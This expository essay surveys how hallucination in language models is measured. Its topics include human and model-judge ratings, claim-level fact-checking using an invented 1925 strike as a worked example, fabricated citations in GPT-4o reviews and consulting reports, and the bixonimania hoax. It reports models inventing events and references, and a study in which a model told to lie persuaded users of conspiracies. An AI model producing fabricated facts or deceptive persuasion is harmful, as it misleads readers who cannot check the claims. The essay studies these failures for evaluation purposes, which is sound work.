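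Readers may not notice a label. In a German experiment covered by Hedrih (2026) in *Marking an informational text as AI-generated does not influence its ratings*, a note that AI had written a short nutrition text made no meaningful difference to how people rated it. Only about 42 per cent of those who read the labelled text reported afterwards that it had mentioned a source. If the label affected only the people who noticed it, a drop of half a point in their ratings would shrink to about 0.2 points in the group average, which is easy to miss. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how readers respond to a label they notice. Missed labels also make the novelist's problem worse, because many visitors to the site could have read past "Here is a fictional account" even if it had stayed attached to the Dock Hill paragraph.

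### Confidence and usefulness

Wrong information can also make people more confident. Chiara Marcoccia, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro ran five experiments with 3,132 participants, who answered six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's shirts in *Bend It Like Beckham*. According to a Hungarian report on the experiments, PCWPlus' *A téves AI-tanácsoktól háromszor pontatlanabbak lettek az emberek*, people who received wrong AI advice gave a third as many correct answers and were more than twice as confident of being right.

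The questions were about details that most viewers barely notice, so viewers had little memory of their own to weigh against the advice. The student who asks about Dock Hill is in the same position, or a worse one, because a viewer can at least watch the film again.

People may also rate false content as more useful. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans talked with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told the model to argue for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. Both versions changed people's beliefs substantially. Participants who talked to the version promoting the conspiracy rated it as more informative and more collaborative, and trusted AI more afterward, than those who talked to the version arguing against it.

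Raters who prefer an invented strike to an admission of ignorance may do so for the same reason. However, later corrections reversed the effect of the false arguments on participants. Telling the model to provide only accurate information also made it much less effective at promoting conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused the task. Costello and colleagues studied deliberate persuasion on subjects with a large public literature, so their figures don't transfer to an obscure strike that a model invents by accident.

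### Scores that measure different things

These results are difficult to compare because researchers have no standard way of asking people to rate hallucination. A review of 64 human evaluations, presented at the International Natural Language Generation Conference in 2025, found wide differences in how studies define and score hallucination.

The Dock Hill paragraph's score depends heavily on the rating method. Four of its ten claims are unsupported. A rater who has to say whether the text contains a hallucination will say yes, and the text fails. A rater who counts claims will put the unsupported share at 40 per cent. On the five-point scale that Nahar and colleagues used, a reader who recognised Red Friday and Herbert Samuel might give it a 3 or 4. Jung and Gonen would count the reply as one hallucination because it did not abstain.

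The choice of measure also affects which text is rated higher. If the paragraph had consisted only of claims 3 to 6, all of its claims would have been unsupported. Adding six true sentences about the coal industry lowers the unsupported share to 40 per cent, but the four invented claims remain, and the true sentences probably make them easier to believe. Both versions would get the same yes-or-no rating, but readers judging overall accuracy could well rate the longer one higher.

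Studies that report a single "quality" score are harder still to use. Such a score might combine grammar, organisation, tone and truth, and a rater who can't check the truth will base the score on the other three. When a paper reports that people rated a model's history writing 4.3 out of 5, the score may be no guide to whether the events took place.

### Model judges

Because human raters are slow and expensive, researchers often use a model judge, a language model that grades another model's output. *ReFACT*, a benchmark presented at the EACL conference in 2026, tests how well models judge scientific answers. It pairs a correct answer to a scientific question with a version containing false information. GPT-4o's F1 score was 0.67 when it judged the answers one at a time, but fell to 0.53 when it saw the two side by side and had to pick out the false one.

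F1 combines two measures. Precision is the share of flagged answers that really are false, and recall is the share of false answers that the judge flags. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a judge reads 100 answers, 50 of them false. It flags 60 answers, and 40 of those are false. Its precision is 40/60, or 0.67, and its recall is 40/50, or 0.80. Its F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is 0.73. F1 is low if either measure is low, so a judge can't get a high F1 by flagging only the two answers it is surest are false.

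A judge that flags every answer as false can still earn a respectable F1 score. With half the answers false, its precision is 0.5, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.67, which is also GPT-4o's score on single answers. This doesn't prove that GPT-4o flagged everything, and some researchers average the F1 for false answers with the F1 for true ones, which would lower that judge's score to 0.33. Still, 0.67 is less impressive than it looks. A judge tossing a coin would score about 0.5, so the side-by-side result of 0.53 is close to guessing.

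The fall is odd, because comparison should make the task easier. The judge knows that one of the two answers is false and only has to choose the more doubtful one. In the usual statistical model of such decisions, a judge who classifies 67 per cent of single answers correctly should get 73 per cent of pairs right. People seem to benefit from comparison. The expert readers in the study by Underwood and colleagues found it easier to recognise real period prose when they could see the imitations beside it. GPT-4o may have judged single answers partly by cues that both answers in a pair share, such as a confident tone or technical vocabulary, which don't help it choose between them. Or it may have handled the paired format badly for reasons unrelated to truth, such as favouring whichever answer came first.

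GPT-4o dates from 2024. Newer judges have more scientific knowledge and can reason before giving a verdict, so they should do better on questions like these. Extra knowledge is less useful for judging an account of Dock Hill, because there is no correct version to recall. Studies of invented material usually give the judge some help. Jung and Gonen told theirs that each name was invented, and Obeso and colleagues let theirs search the web.

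### Text that looks professional

Models also seem to accept false statements more often when the text looks professional. Omar and colleagues (2026), writing in *The Lancet Digital Health*, tested 20 models on medical misinformation, including social media posts and real hospital discharge notes into which the researchers had inserted a false recommendation. The models accepted the false claims in just under half of the tests with hospital notes and about 9 per cent of those with social media posts.

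The two sets of texts differ in more than register, so the clinical register may not explain this result by itself. Health myths that circulate on social media are often well known, and the training data contain many articles that debunk them. A false recommendation inserted into one patient's notes is new, so nobody has written a rebuttal, and it appears among genuine clinical details. To isolate the effect of register, researchers would have to write the same false recommendation both as a discharge note and as a casual post, just as the Radboud experiment varied fluency separately from truth.

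Even without that test, the result is a problem for automated grading of scholarly prose. Like the Dock Hill paragraph, the discharge notes mix a few false statements with true ones. If a judge is most lenient with such text, it will make its worst mistakes on the documents where readers most need its help. However, the result comes from a test of whether models accept a claim they read in a document, and a model explicitly told to look for errors might accept fewer false claims.

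### Two ratings and a search engine

Evaluations should rate fluency and factual accuracy separately. As in machine translation, raters can judge fluency from the text alone, but they need something to compare the text with to judge its accuracy. For an account of a strike, they need newspapers, archives and a search engine.

It would be better for different people to rate fluency and factual grounding. A rater who has just marked a paragraph as elegant may be reluctant to call it false, and one who has found an invented footnote may start to see faults in the prose. If the same people must rate both, the researcher can randomise the order and check whether it changes the scores.

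Raters who judge truth also need time and a form that offers "no evidence found" as well as "true" and "false". The researcher made up the name, so they can decide how to count "no evidence found" answers.

The texts should include accounts of real but obscure strikes. Without them, a rater could get a perfect score by rejecting every strike they had never heard of. In a set of 50 invented strikes and 50 obscure real ones, that strategy would be right only half the time, so the results would show whether raters had learned to check the accounts or were just rejecting unfamiliar ones.

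The main difficulty is the time this takes. If looking up one account takes ten minutes, 100 accounts with two raters each require more than 33 hours of work, compared with about three hours at the pace of the participants in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues. People could save time by checking a random sample and leaving the rest to a model judge with a search tool. Yazan and colleagues found that users who consulted additional AI sources tended to be more accurate, which gives some support for using a second model. But those users chose to consult more sources, and they may have been more careful in other ways too. The human sample would show how often the judge is wrong, but only if the raters had looked things up themselves. If they had only read the text, they could often agree with the judge just because the text was convincing.

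## How the facts in the text are checked

The usual way to check a text is to split it into atomic claims, look for evidence on each, and divide the number of supported claims by the total. The Dock Hill paragraph describes a strike that never happened, but six of its ten claims are supported, so it scores 60 per cent.

### Supported claims divided by all claims

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, used this method to grade biographies. They asked three AI products to describe the lives of 183 people who had Wikipedia pages, and paid freelancers to check each claim against Wikipedia. They judged whole sentences to be too large a unit, because 40 per cent of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims. For a reply *y* with a list of claims *A*, and a knowledge source *C*, the score is

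*f*(*y*) = (number of claims in *A* that *C* supports) / (number of claims in *A*)

A model's FActScore is the average of *f*(*y*) over the replies in which the model does not abstain. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, scored 42.5 per cent, ChatGPT scored 58.3 per cent, and Perplexity, which searches the web, scored 71.5 per cent. *ElementCheck* (2026), which presents a newer checking method, credits FActScore as the first method to fact-check long texts using atomic claims.

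Checking one biography by hand cost about $4, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version that retrieves passages from Wikipedia and asks a language model whether each claim is true. When ChatGPT judged InstructGPT's claims without the passages, it accepted 82 per cent of them, nearly twice the share that people had found support for. With the passages, it accepted 48 per cent. The best automatic score for each product came within 2 percentage points of the human score, but wrong verdicts in opposite directions cancel out in these scores, so individual claims can still be mislabelled.

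SAFE (Wei et al., 2024) searches the web instead of relying on one encyclopedia. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) describes splitting, searching and verifying as the basis of most work on the accuracy of long answers.

Later methods are more selective about which claims they extract. According to *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), FActScore's extraction step suits only biographies. VeriScore, a successor from 2024, extracts only verifiable claims and uses the surrounding sentences to interpret them. Historical claims often need that context. "The strike lasted eleven weeks" is true of some strike, so a search for those words alone might find a match even if the text describes a different one.

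### Scoring the Dock Hill paragraph

Claims 3 to 6, about the strike, are unsupported and lower the paragraph's score to 60 per cent, which is still slightly above ChatGPT's average for real people.

An account of a real strike would get the same score if it had the date, cause, length and outcome right but made four mistakes about the national background. A historian could correct and use that account, but not the Dock Hill paragraph, because no true version of claims 3 to 6 exists. Yet adding ten more true statements about the coal industry would raise the paragraph's score to 80 per cent.

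Biographies largely avoid this problem because most of their claims are about the subject. ChatGPT's score fell from 80 per cent for the best-known people in the sample to 16 per cent for the most obscure. Everyone in the sample had a Wikipedia page, so the annotators never had to check whether the subject existed. Accounts of a historical event also describe its context, which a model can get right even when the event is fictitious.

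The score also depends on how the checker treats irrelevant claims. Min and colleagues let annotators mark a claim as irrelevant if it had nothing to do with the request or if it depended on an earlier unsupported claim. Claims 4 to 6 meet the second condition because they all depend on claim 3. The published FActScore figures include irrelevant claims in the total, which would leave the paragraph at 60 per cent. A checker who dropped claims 4 to 6 would divide six by seven and report 86 per cent, so the account would score higher because its inventions build on one another. If the checker instead dropped the six background claims as irrelevant to a question about Dock Hill, the score would be zero out of four.

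*Two-Level Meta-Rubrics* objects more generally to treating an answer as a flat list of independent true-or-false checks, because such a list can't express how the facts are ordered or grouped. The list of ten claims doesn't show that three of them depend on a fourth. It also leaves out the word "nevertheless", which links the invented strike to the real subsidy.

### Looking for the event first

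A checker can fix the method by first looking for evidence that the central event took place. The checker then separates the claims about that event from those that would be true even if it had not happened, and gives each claim one of three verdicts.

| Part of the paragraph | Claims | Supported | Contradicted | No evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The strike began in October 1925 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
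| Cause, length and outcome | 4–6 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| National background | 1, 2, 7–10 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Details of the strike can count as supported only if the strike itself does. Let *E* be 1 if the checker finds evidence of the event and 0 otherwise. The score for the claims about the event is then

*E* × (supported claims about the event) / (all claims about the event)

This is zero for Dock Hill, even if a search finds another strike that lasted eleven weeks. The order also saves work, because if the search for the strike fails, three further searches are unnecessary.

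Some claims need rewording before a checker can sort them. In claim 7, Herbert Samuel heads a Royal Commission "by then", meaning by the end of the invented strike. The commission is real, so the claim belongs with the background once "by then" is replaced with a date.

*EAVer* (2026) describes a system that already does part of this. A language model groups the claims by the person or thing they concern and runs one search for each group, so claims 3 to 6 would probably all pass or all fail. But it searches only if its confidence in at least one claim in the group is medium or low. If the model were highly confident that the strike happened, it could pass all four claims without a search. The system also labels claims only as supported or unsupported, which merges the last two columns of the table.

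In *HALoGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) tested whether models would accept events that could not have happened. HALoGEN has nine tasks, each with its own automatic checker. In tasks where a model should answer, the checker looks up each claim, for instance by searching for a software package in the official index. In tasks where it should decline, the checker counts any reply that complies with the request as an error.

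One of these tasks pairs historical figures whose lives did not overlap, such as Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt, and asks about their "famous meeting". Across 1,500 such requests, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B accepted none of the meetings, Mistral 7B accepted 68 per cent and Falcon 40B accepted 78 per cent. These models are now old. The zeros are also inexact, because the responses were judged by a language model that agreed with human labels on only 83 per cent of a sample of 100.

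Watt died in 1819 and Nietzsche was born in 1844, so these two dates are enough to rule out the meeting. No date rules out a strike at Dock Hill, but a complete register of British collieries in 1925 would come close to doing so if it listed no colliery of that name. Without such a register, a checker can report only "no evidence", because an empty search result, like the one Jung and Gonen got from their corpus, shows only that the records searched contain no match.

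Min and colleagues label a claim "not supported" whether the source contradicts it or just lacks evidence for it. When they re-examined 30 such claims from Perplexity, a single sentence in Wikipedia was enough to contradict each of 13. For another 7 they had to read the whole page, and the main evidence was often that it failed to mention something it should have. In 3 cases the annotators had made a mistake, typically because the person's own page did not mention the fact. Users need to know which kind of failure occurred, because a claim that lacks evidence, unlike a contradicted one, may be true and worth checking in other sources.

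### A life in invented scenes

*Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (Renze, 2026) describes a fact-check of a book about Renze's own life. In 2025, Renze used several OpenAI models to draft 366 first-person entries, one for each day of the year, each built around a personal memory. Before publication, an AI auditor compared the main scene in every entry with her memoirs, talks and other records.

| Verdict | Meaning | Days | Share |
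|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | The records confirm the scene | 12 | 3.3% |
| Weak | Real people or places, but an invented scene | 227 | 62.0% |
| Unverified | The records contain nothing to tie the scene to | 108 | 29.5% |
| Contradicted | The scene includes something false about her life | 19 | 5.2% |

Among the inventions that recurred were children she does not have, a car accident in adulthood and a conference keynote in Antarctica.

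Grading scenes instead of claims avoids giving credit for background. A weak entry may contain several true sentences about her employer or her city, but a reader would mostly remember the scene. Renze describes the 354 days without a confirmed scene as verification failures, not fabrications, because much of what happens in a life leaves no record. The records contradict only 19 of them. At least once, the auditor also flagged statements about her education that she later confirmed were true.

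The models had little information about her life, which makes the failure rate less surprising. The format called for a memory every day, but the documented inputs were a template, two sample entries and a quotation. The models could do little except invent memories, much as they would invent a strike for the novelist who asked for one.

Renze repeated the exercise for 60 of the days with newer models. Given the same inputs, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 produced no scenes that the raters could confirm. In another run, GPT-5.4 also received excerpts from her records, with instructions to use only confirmed material and to say when it did not know. The raters then confirmed 10 of its 60 scenes.

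Language models gave all but four of the original verdicts, and Renze settled those four herself. Other language models later re-rated samples of the entries and agreed with the auditor at least 95 per cent of the time on whether the records confirmed a scene. They agreed much less about the weak category. In one disputed entry, Renze works 80-hour weeks at Evernote, a software company. She did work there, but no record gives the hours. The auditor called the entry unverified, while two later raters called it weak.

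Renze presents real people and places in invented scenes as the main kind of failure. But the share of entries rated weak in the 2025 book's samples ranged from 27 to 82 per cent depending on the rater, and only 1 of GPT-5.4's 60 entries was rated weak when the model had no records. The finding that the records rarely confirmed a scene is much firmer. Renze proposes that in future audits a real name used only as background should not make a scene weak. The Dock Hill paragraph would then count as unverified, because Herbert Samuel and Red Friday take no part in the strike.

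Language models also drafted the paper. An outside review found that an earlier version wrongly described the auditor's verdicts as done only by humans.

### Three checks on a reference

Each reference is checked for whether the source exists, whether its details are given correctly, and whether it supports the sentence that cites it. The invented article by Hughes on house coal at Dock Hill fails the first check. A real history of British mining, cited with accurate details as the source for the length of the Dock Hill strike, would pass the first two and fail the third.

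Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, carried out the first two checks on 176 references from six literature reviews on mental health that GPT-4o wrote for them in June 2025. They searched several databases for each reference and, if they found nothing, looked through the journal issue where the article had supposedly appeared. GPT-4o had fabricated 35 of the references (19.9 per cent). Of the 141 real ones, 64 contained errors, so 77 of the 176 (44 per cent) were fully accurate. In their conclusion, the researchers give the share of fabricated or inaccurate references as nearly two-thirds, but by their own counts it is 56 per cent.

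The fabrication rate was 6 per cent for reviews of depression, 28 per cent for binge eating disorder and 29 per cent for body dysmorphic disorder, on which there is less research. These figures are rough because there were only two reviews per disorder.

Many of the fabricated references came with a digital object identifier, or DOI, a permanent code that links to a publication. GPT-4o supplied 33 of these codes, and 21 led to a real article on an unrelated subject. A program that tested only whether the link worked would have passed all 21. A checker has to compare the linked article's title with the title in the reference.

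Walters and Wilder, in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (2023), checked 636 references in short papers on 42 topics. According to Linardon and colleagues, Walters and Wilder found that GPT-3.5 had fabricated 55 per cent of its references and GPT-4 had fabricated 18 per cent. GPT-4o did no better than GPT-4, though the two tests covered different topics.

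Models can now search for sources, which should make outright fabrication rarer, but Fan and colleagues still found incorrect references in the replies of recent models. *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the detection company GPTZero found more than 100 invented references in at least 53 papers from the conference. Some were entirely made up, and others were subtly altered versions of real references. These counts show that invented references get past authors and reviewers, but we can't use them to calculate how often any model invents references, because nobody knows which models the authors used or how many correct references those models supplied.

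The third check, whether the source supports the claim, is the slowest because someone has to read the source. HALoGEN omits this check. One of its tasks asks models for references that support false claims, and its checker searches for the titles in Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine. GPT-4 supplied references for 48 per cent of these requests, and about a third of the titles did not exist. Ravichander and colleagues note that even the real references might not support the claims.

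### The KPMG report

In October 2025, the consulting firm KPMG published a report on customer experience and AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user. In June 2026, GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* examined the report's 45 references. Only five cited a real source accurately. Another 28 had wrong titles or other errors but seemed to match a real source, and the other 12 were too vague to identify.

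GPTZero also checked whether each source it could identify supported the claim in the report. The counts below combine both sets of results.

| Reference | Supports the claim | Partly supports it | Does not support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate (5) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Real source, wrong details (28) | 11 | 5 | 12 |
| Total (33) | 12 | 7 | 14 |

Correct details in a reference did not indicate that the source supported the claim. Only one of the five accurate references fully supported its claim, compared with 11 of the 28 faulty ones. Five is a very small sample, and some of the verdicts are debatable. GPTZero marked one source as only partial support because it seemed too poor for a human researcher to choose, and rejected another because the footnote appeared to come two paragraphs too late. GPTZero also sells the software that flagged the references. Some failures are clear, however, such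 as the report's use of a 2019 press release from a Japanese railway company as evidence that the company used AI agents. The press release does not mention AI.

Organisations described in KPMG's report provided stronger evidence. Transport for London, the Swiss railways, the NHS and the bank UBS complained to the *Financial Times* that KPMG had misdescribed how they use AI, according to The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report*. KPMG withdrew the report and began an investigation. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) notes that the extent of AI's involvement remains unconfirmed.

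A similar case followed in July 2026, when GPTZero found fabricated references in four reports by PwC Middle East. *PwC Middle East Reports Found Riddled with AI-Generated Misinformation* (2026), an OECD summary labeled as AI-generated, describes the incident.

### When the model has a document

The model's task is easier when it is given a document, because it only has to check whether the document mentions an event, not whether the event happened anywhere in the world.

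Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, tested five models on an invented universe called the Book of Veyra. A program built its 8,780 solar systems, guilds and creatures from tables of syllables and numbers, so no model could have learned about them in training. The models, which included Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, received between 2,000 and 512,000 tokens of the text at a time. In 5,760 responses to questions about facts the text never stated, no model invented an answer. The models did slightly worse on questions that assumed something false about the text, but even in the worst condition they accepted the false assumption in only 8.3 per cent of cases.

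By a common rule of thumb, if *n* independent trials produce no cases, the true rate is below about 3/*n*, which here is 0.05 per cent. Eliav asked the models each question three times, so the trials were not fully independent and the limit should be somewhat higher. A model can also avoid inventing facts by refusing to answer, but one that refuses almost everything is of little use. Outright refusals rose from 0 to between 79 and 90 per cent as the text approached the largest amount a model could handle.

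Renze's experiment had a much worse result, even though GPT-5.4 had excerpts and was allowed to say that it did not know. The task probably explains the difference. A model can say in one sentence that a document doesn't mention something, but to fill a page with a personal memory, it has to invent one unless the document contains it. If so, a short leaflet on Dock Hill would better protect a student who asks when the strike ended than one who asks for a thousand words about the strike.

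The document may also be false. In *A Glitch in the Matrix?*, Monea, Peyrard and colleagues (2023) created Fakepedia, a collection of paragraphs that contradict well-known facts, for example by implying that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. They asked models to choose between Rome, which they call the "grounded" answer because it is faithful to the context, and Paris, the factual one. The table shows how often some of the models chose the grounded answer.

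| Model | Told to rely only on the text | Not told |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 92% | 90% |
| Llama 2 70B | 90% | 73% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28% | 1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 22% | 1% |

Monea and colleagues call GPT-4 Turbo's results surprisingly poor. That judgement is fair when the user has asked for an answer from the text alone, but a tourist reading a false web page would be better off with GPT-4 Turbo than with Mistral. A single accuracy figure would reward either following the text or departing from it, and penalise the other. The models date from 2023, so the percentages are now mostly of historical interest.

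A model that has learned that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris has some basis for rejecting the paragraph about it. But the model has learned nothing about the Dock Hill strike that could conflict with a leaflet, so it would probably follow the leaflet.

### A disease with its own literature

Web searches have the same weakness, because they can return pages that somebody made up. In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented bixonimania, an eye condition supposedly linked to screen use. They described it in two blog posts and two papers on a preprint server, where researchers post work before peer review.

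The papers contained obvious clues that they were fake. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which draws partly on a report in *Nature*. The acknowledgements thanked colleagues at the Starship Enterprise, and at least one paper stated that it was made up.

By April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot was calling bixonimania an "intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini was attributing it to blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. Some users got such replies when they asked about discoloured eyelids without naming the disease, so the false premise did not always come from the user. Some scientists also cited the preprints, apparently without reading them.

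The checks described above would have missed the hoax. A program that split a chatbot's answer into claims and searched the web would have found support for the claim that blue light causes bixonimania. A correct reference to one of the preprints would have passed all three checks, since the paper existed, the details matched and the text supported the claim. Counting sources would not have helped either, because the two blog posts, the two preprints and the articles citing them all go back to one team in Gothenburg. The hoax would have been discovered only if someone had read a preprint to the end or looked for a doctor who had seen a patient with the condition.

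The preprint server has since removed the papers, and journalists have explained the hoax. Even so, Futurism reports that in 2026 ChatGPT described bixonimania as probably made up, and a few days later as real.

Evidence for the strike at Dock Hill could appear in the same way. Once a local-history site posts the novelist's paragraph, a checker who searches for the strike will find a page that supports claims 3 to 6, and *E* will change from 0 to 1. To avoid this, the checker has to find out where the page got its information. For a strike in 1925, the original source should be something written at the time, such as a newspaper report or the minutes of a union meeting.

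## What the gap says about language models

The four invented claims in the Dock Hill paragraph read as smoothly as the six true ones. Scholars have explained this kind of gap between fluency and accuracy in at least four ways: models never learn what words mean, they have a command of language but can't use it well, they are indifferent to truth, or they play a role. A fifth view is that models often have information about what they don't know but fail to act on it.

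Three results can help decide between these explanations. Models often deny an invented event when asked whether it happened, yet describe it when the question assumes it happened. Models from different developers perform very differently on the same questions. Activations inside a model track whether a name is familiar. These results don't support an explanation that would have fitted the opposite results equally well.

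### What good style is worth as evidence

All five views are compatible with the more modest claim that a model's fluency is no evidence that its text is true. But readers do use style as evidence. In *On trusting chatbots* (2025), Magnus gives the example of trusting an account of high-energy physics partly because its author writes like a physicist.

With human authors this can be reasonable. Suppose 80 per cent of accurate accounts of pit strikes read like a historian's work, but only 20 per cent of inaccurate ones do. A reader who begins with even odds and then notices the style should conclude that the account is probably accurate:

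*P*(accurate | style) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

If a model writes 99 per cent of its accounts in that style, whether or not they are accurate, the same sum gives 0.5, so the reader learns nothing from the style. This is true however often the model is right. If 95 per cent of its accounts were accurate, the probability that an account is accurate would be 95 per cent before and after the reader noticed the style. An uninformative style therefore can't show that a model lacks knowledge.

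*Beyond Hallucinations* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2025) conflates a warning to users not to mistake fluent answers for true ones with the claim that models lack causal understanding. The warning is good advice, but it would be just as sound if models understood a great deal.

Magnus defends the stronger claim, that a chatbot has a model of discourse and no model of the world. He considers an objection based on an experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues, who trained a language model on transcripts of the board game Othello and found that it represented the state of the board internally. Magnus replies that this model was trained only on Othello games, whereas a chatbot also learns from what people write about the game and about Shakespeare's play of the same name. He concludes that any representation of the board in a chatbot would be "merely a virtual model inside its model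 of all of discourse".

That might explain why a chatbot makes illegal moves, but if something in the network changes as the pieces move, the network still holds information about the board. Similarly, a model that reliably dates Red Friday holds some information about 1925. Magnus could still deny that this is knowledge, because most accounts of knowledge require belief and he thinks chatbots have no beliefs in the usual sense. That denial would depend on a theory of belief, and a model's account of an invented strike is not evidence for or against such a theory.

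### The octopus on the cable

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that training on the form of language alone "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning" (quoted in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, 2021). They used "meaning" for the link between words and what speakers use them to communicate. Guerzhoy (2024) retells their thought experiment in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*. An intelligent octopus taps into an undersea cable that two people use to exchange messages. It learns the patterns well enough to pass for one of the people, although it has never seen anything above the water. Bender and Koller expected harder questions to expose it. One of their examples is a message with instructions for building a coconut catapult, which would mean nothing to the octopus because it has never encountered coconuts or catapults.

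Bender and Koller's octopus argument applies equally to the invented Dock Hill strike and the general strike of 1926, because the octopus has seen neither. It could still tell them apart from form alone, because many messages would mention the general strike and none would mention Dock Hill. The internal familiarity signals are therefore no evidence against the argument, since a model could abstain on every invented name without understanding what a strike is.

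The effect of the question's wording looks more like the exposure they expected. GPT-OSS 20B, for instance, rarely confirmed that an invented thing existed but usually gave a location when asked where it was. A speaker who understood "When did the strike end?" would realise that it has no answer if there was no strike. But people who understand language also miss false presuppositions. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took onto the ark, many answer "two", although the ark was Noah's.

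Bender and Koller's argument is about what is possible in principle, and it applies to every developer's models because they all learn from text. It therefore can't explain why Gemma 3 12B described so many more invented events than Qwen 2.5 7B did. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* accepts the argument if meaning is a relation between language and something outside it, but notes that not every mainstream definition requires this. It also criticizes other authors for citing Bender and Koller as if they had found a particular fault in recent models that better training might repair.

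Other critics attack the thought experiment itself. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) objects that an octopus lonely enough to join a conversation must already have some idea of what communication is. It also distinguishes understanding as structural knowledge (how things relate to each other), for which text is enough, from understanding as the ability to act in the world, which also takes motor skills. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) doubts that the thought experiment is a good test of understanding, because it shares the severe drawbacks of Turing's original test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person.

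*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) goes further, using evidence from text, images, sound and neural signals to argue that the statistics of text can encode an implicit grounding in the world. If so, the octopus might learn a good deal about coconuts, but it still couldn't work out whether a particular strike took place. Even someone who has spent a lifetime in the coalfields and understands what a strike is could be wrong about whether one happened at Dock Hill.

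### Good at language, uneven at using it

*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes formal competence from functional competence. Formal competence is knowledge of the rules and patterns of a language. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) lists what this includes, from sounds and word forms to syntax and the meanings of words. Functional competence is the ability to understand and use language in the world, which also draws on reasoning, knowledge of situations and a sense of what other people intend. Mahowald and colleagues base the distinction on neuroscience. For example, some people with aphasia have lost much of their grammar but can still solve logic puzzles.

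"Dissociating language and thought in large language models" describes models as surprisingly good at formal competence, the knowledge of linguistic rules and patterns, but patchy at functional competence, the ability to understand and use language in the world. Functional competence often needs specialised fine-tuning or an external tool. We should therefore expect a model to write a grammatical account of a strike that never happened. We should also expect large differences between developers' models, because developers fine-tune them differently, and expect a search tool to help, as Jung and Gonen observed in chat products.

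The distinction between language and thought fits the effect of wording less well, because the important division here is within functional competence. Models use functional competence both to judge that a strike is unknown and to reject a question that assumes it happened, yet many do the first far more reliably than the second.

Academic register is also hard to classify. Placing "perhaps" grammatically is a formal skill, but knowing which figures historians hedge requires some knowledge of how they work. The fluency of a model that hedges in the right places therefore goes beyond formal competence.

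*The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) questions the evidence from the brain. Even if adults use different mechanisms for language and for other thinking, the two need not have developed separately, and language may shape thought in ways that studies of aphasia don't test. The analogy between brains and models is weaker still because a model learns both grammar and facts by predicting the same text. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* discusses the suggestion that models might reason better if the two abilities were as separate in them as in the brain. The separation would then be a goal for developers rather than an explanation of how current models fail.

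### Indifference to truth

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished bullshit from lying. A liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it, while a bullshitter doesn't care what the truth is. *Large language models and their big bullshit potential* (Fisher, 2024) gives the example of a visiting politician who tells an audience that the town's people make it wonderful, without knowing or caring whether they do.

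In 2024 Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied the idea to ChatGPT. They call an utterance "soft" bullshit if its producer is indifferent to its truth but doesn't intend to mislead anyone about what they are doing, and "hard" bullshit if the producer does intend this. They argue that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind and, more tentatively, that it may produce the hard kind, since its designers built it to sound like someone with beliefs and intentions.

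On this view, models answer the two kinds of question about Dock Hill differently because they give whatever reply sounds right. "No" sounds natural when the question is whether the strike happened, and a date sounds natural when the question is when it ended. That fits the results well. The differences between developers are harder to explain this way, because Hicks and colleagues count a chatbot's correct statements as bullshit too. By their standard, a model that abstains on nine invented events out of ten is as much a bullshitter as one that describes nine out of ten. Their position is consistent, but it ignores what matters most to the student who asked about the strike, which is how often a model describes events that never happened.

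Fisher's definition does capture it. She worries that indifference is a state of mind, and that something without a mind can't be a speaker. Wind in the trees may make a sound like "shhh", but nobody has told anyone to be quiet. She therefore counts a model as bullshitting when it answers a request for facts without first assessing whether its statement is true or false. This excludes the novelist's paragraph, which both sides know to be performative. Under this definition, bullshitting is also avoidable, because a developer can add safeguards.

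In October 2023, Fisher asked ChatGPT about a fictitious event, the former prime minister John Major falling into a pond. It described the fall, the photographers who captured it and his good-natured smile as he emerged, and called the episode an enduring moment in British political history. In November, ChatGPT replied to the same prompt that there was no widely known or documented incident of this kind. Fisher had the impression that it had begun to check its possible outputs for accuracy, though she doesn't claim to know what caused the change.

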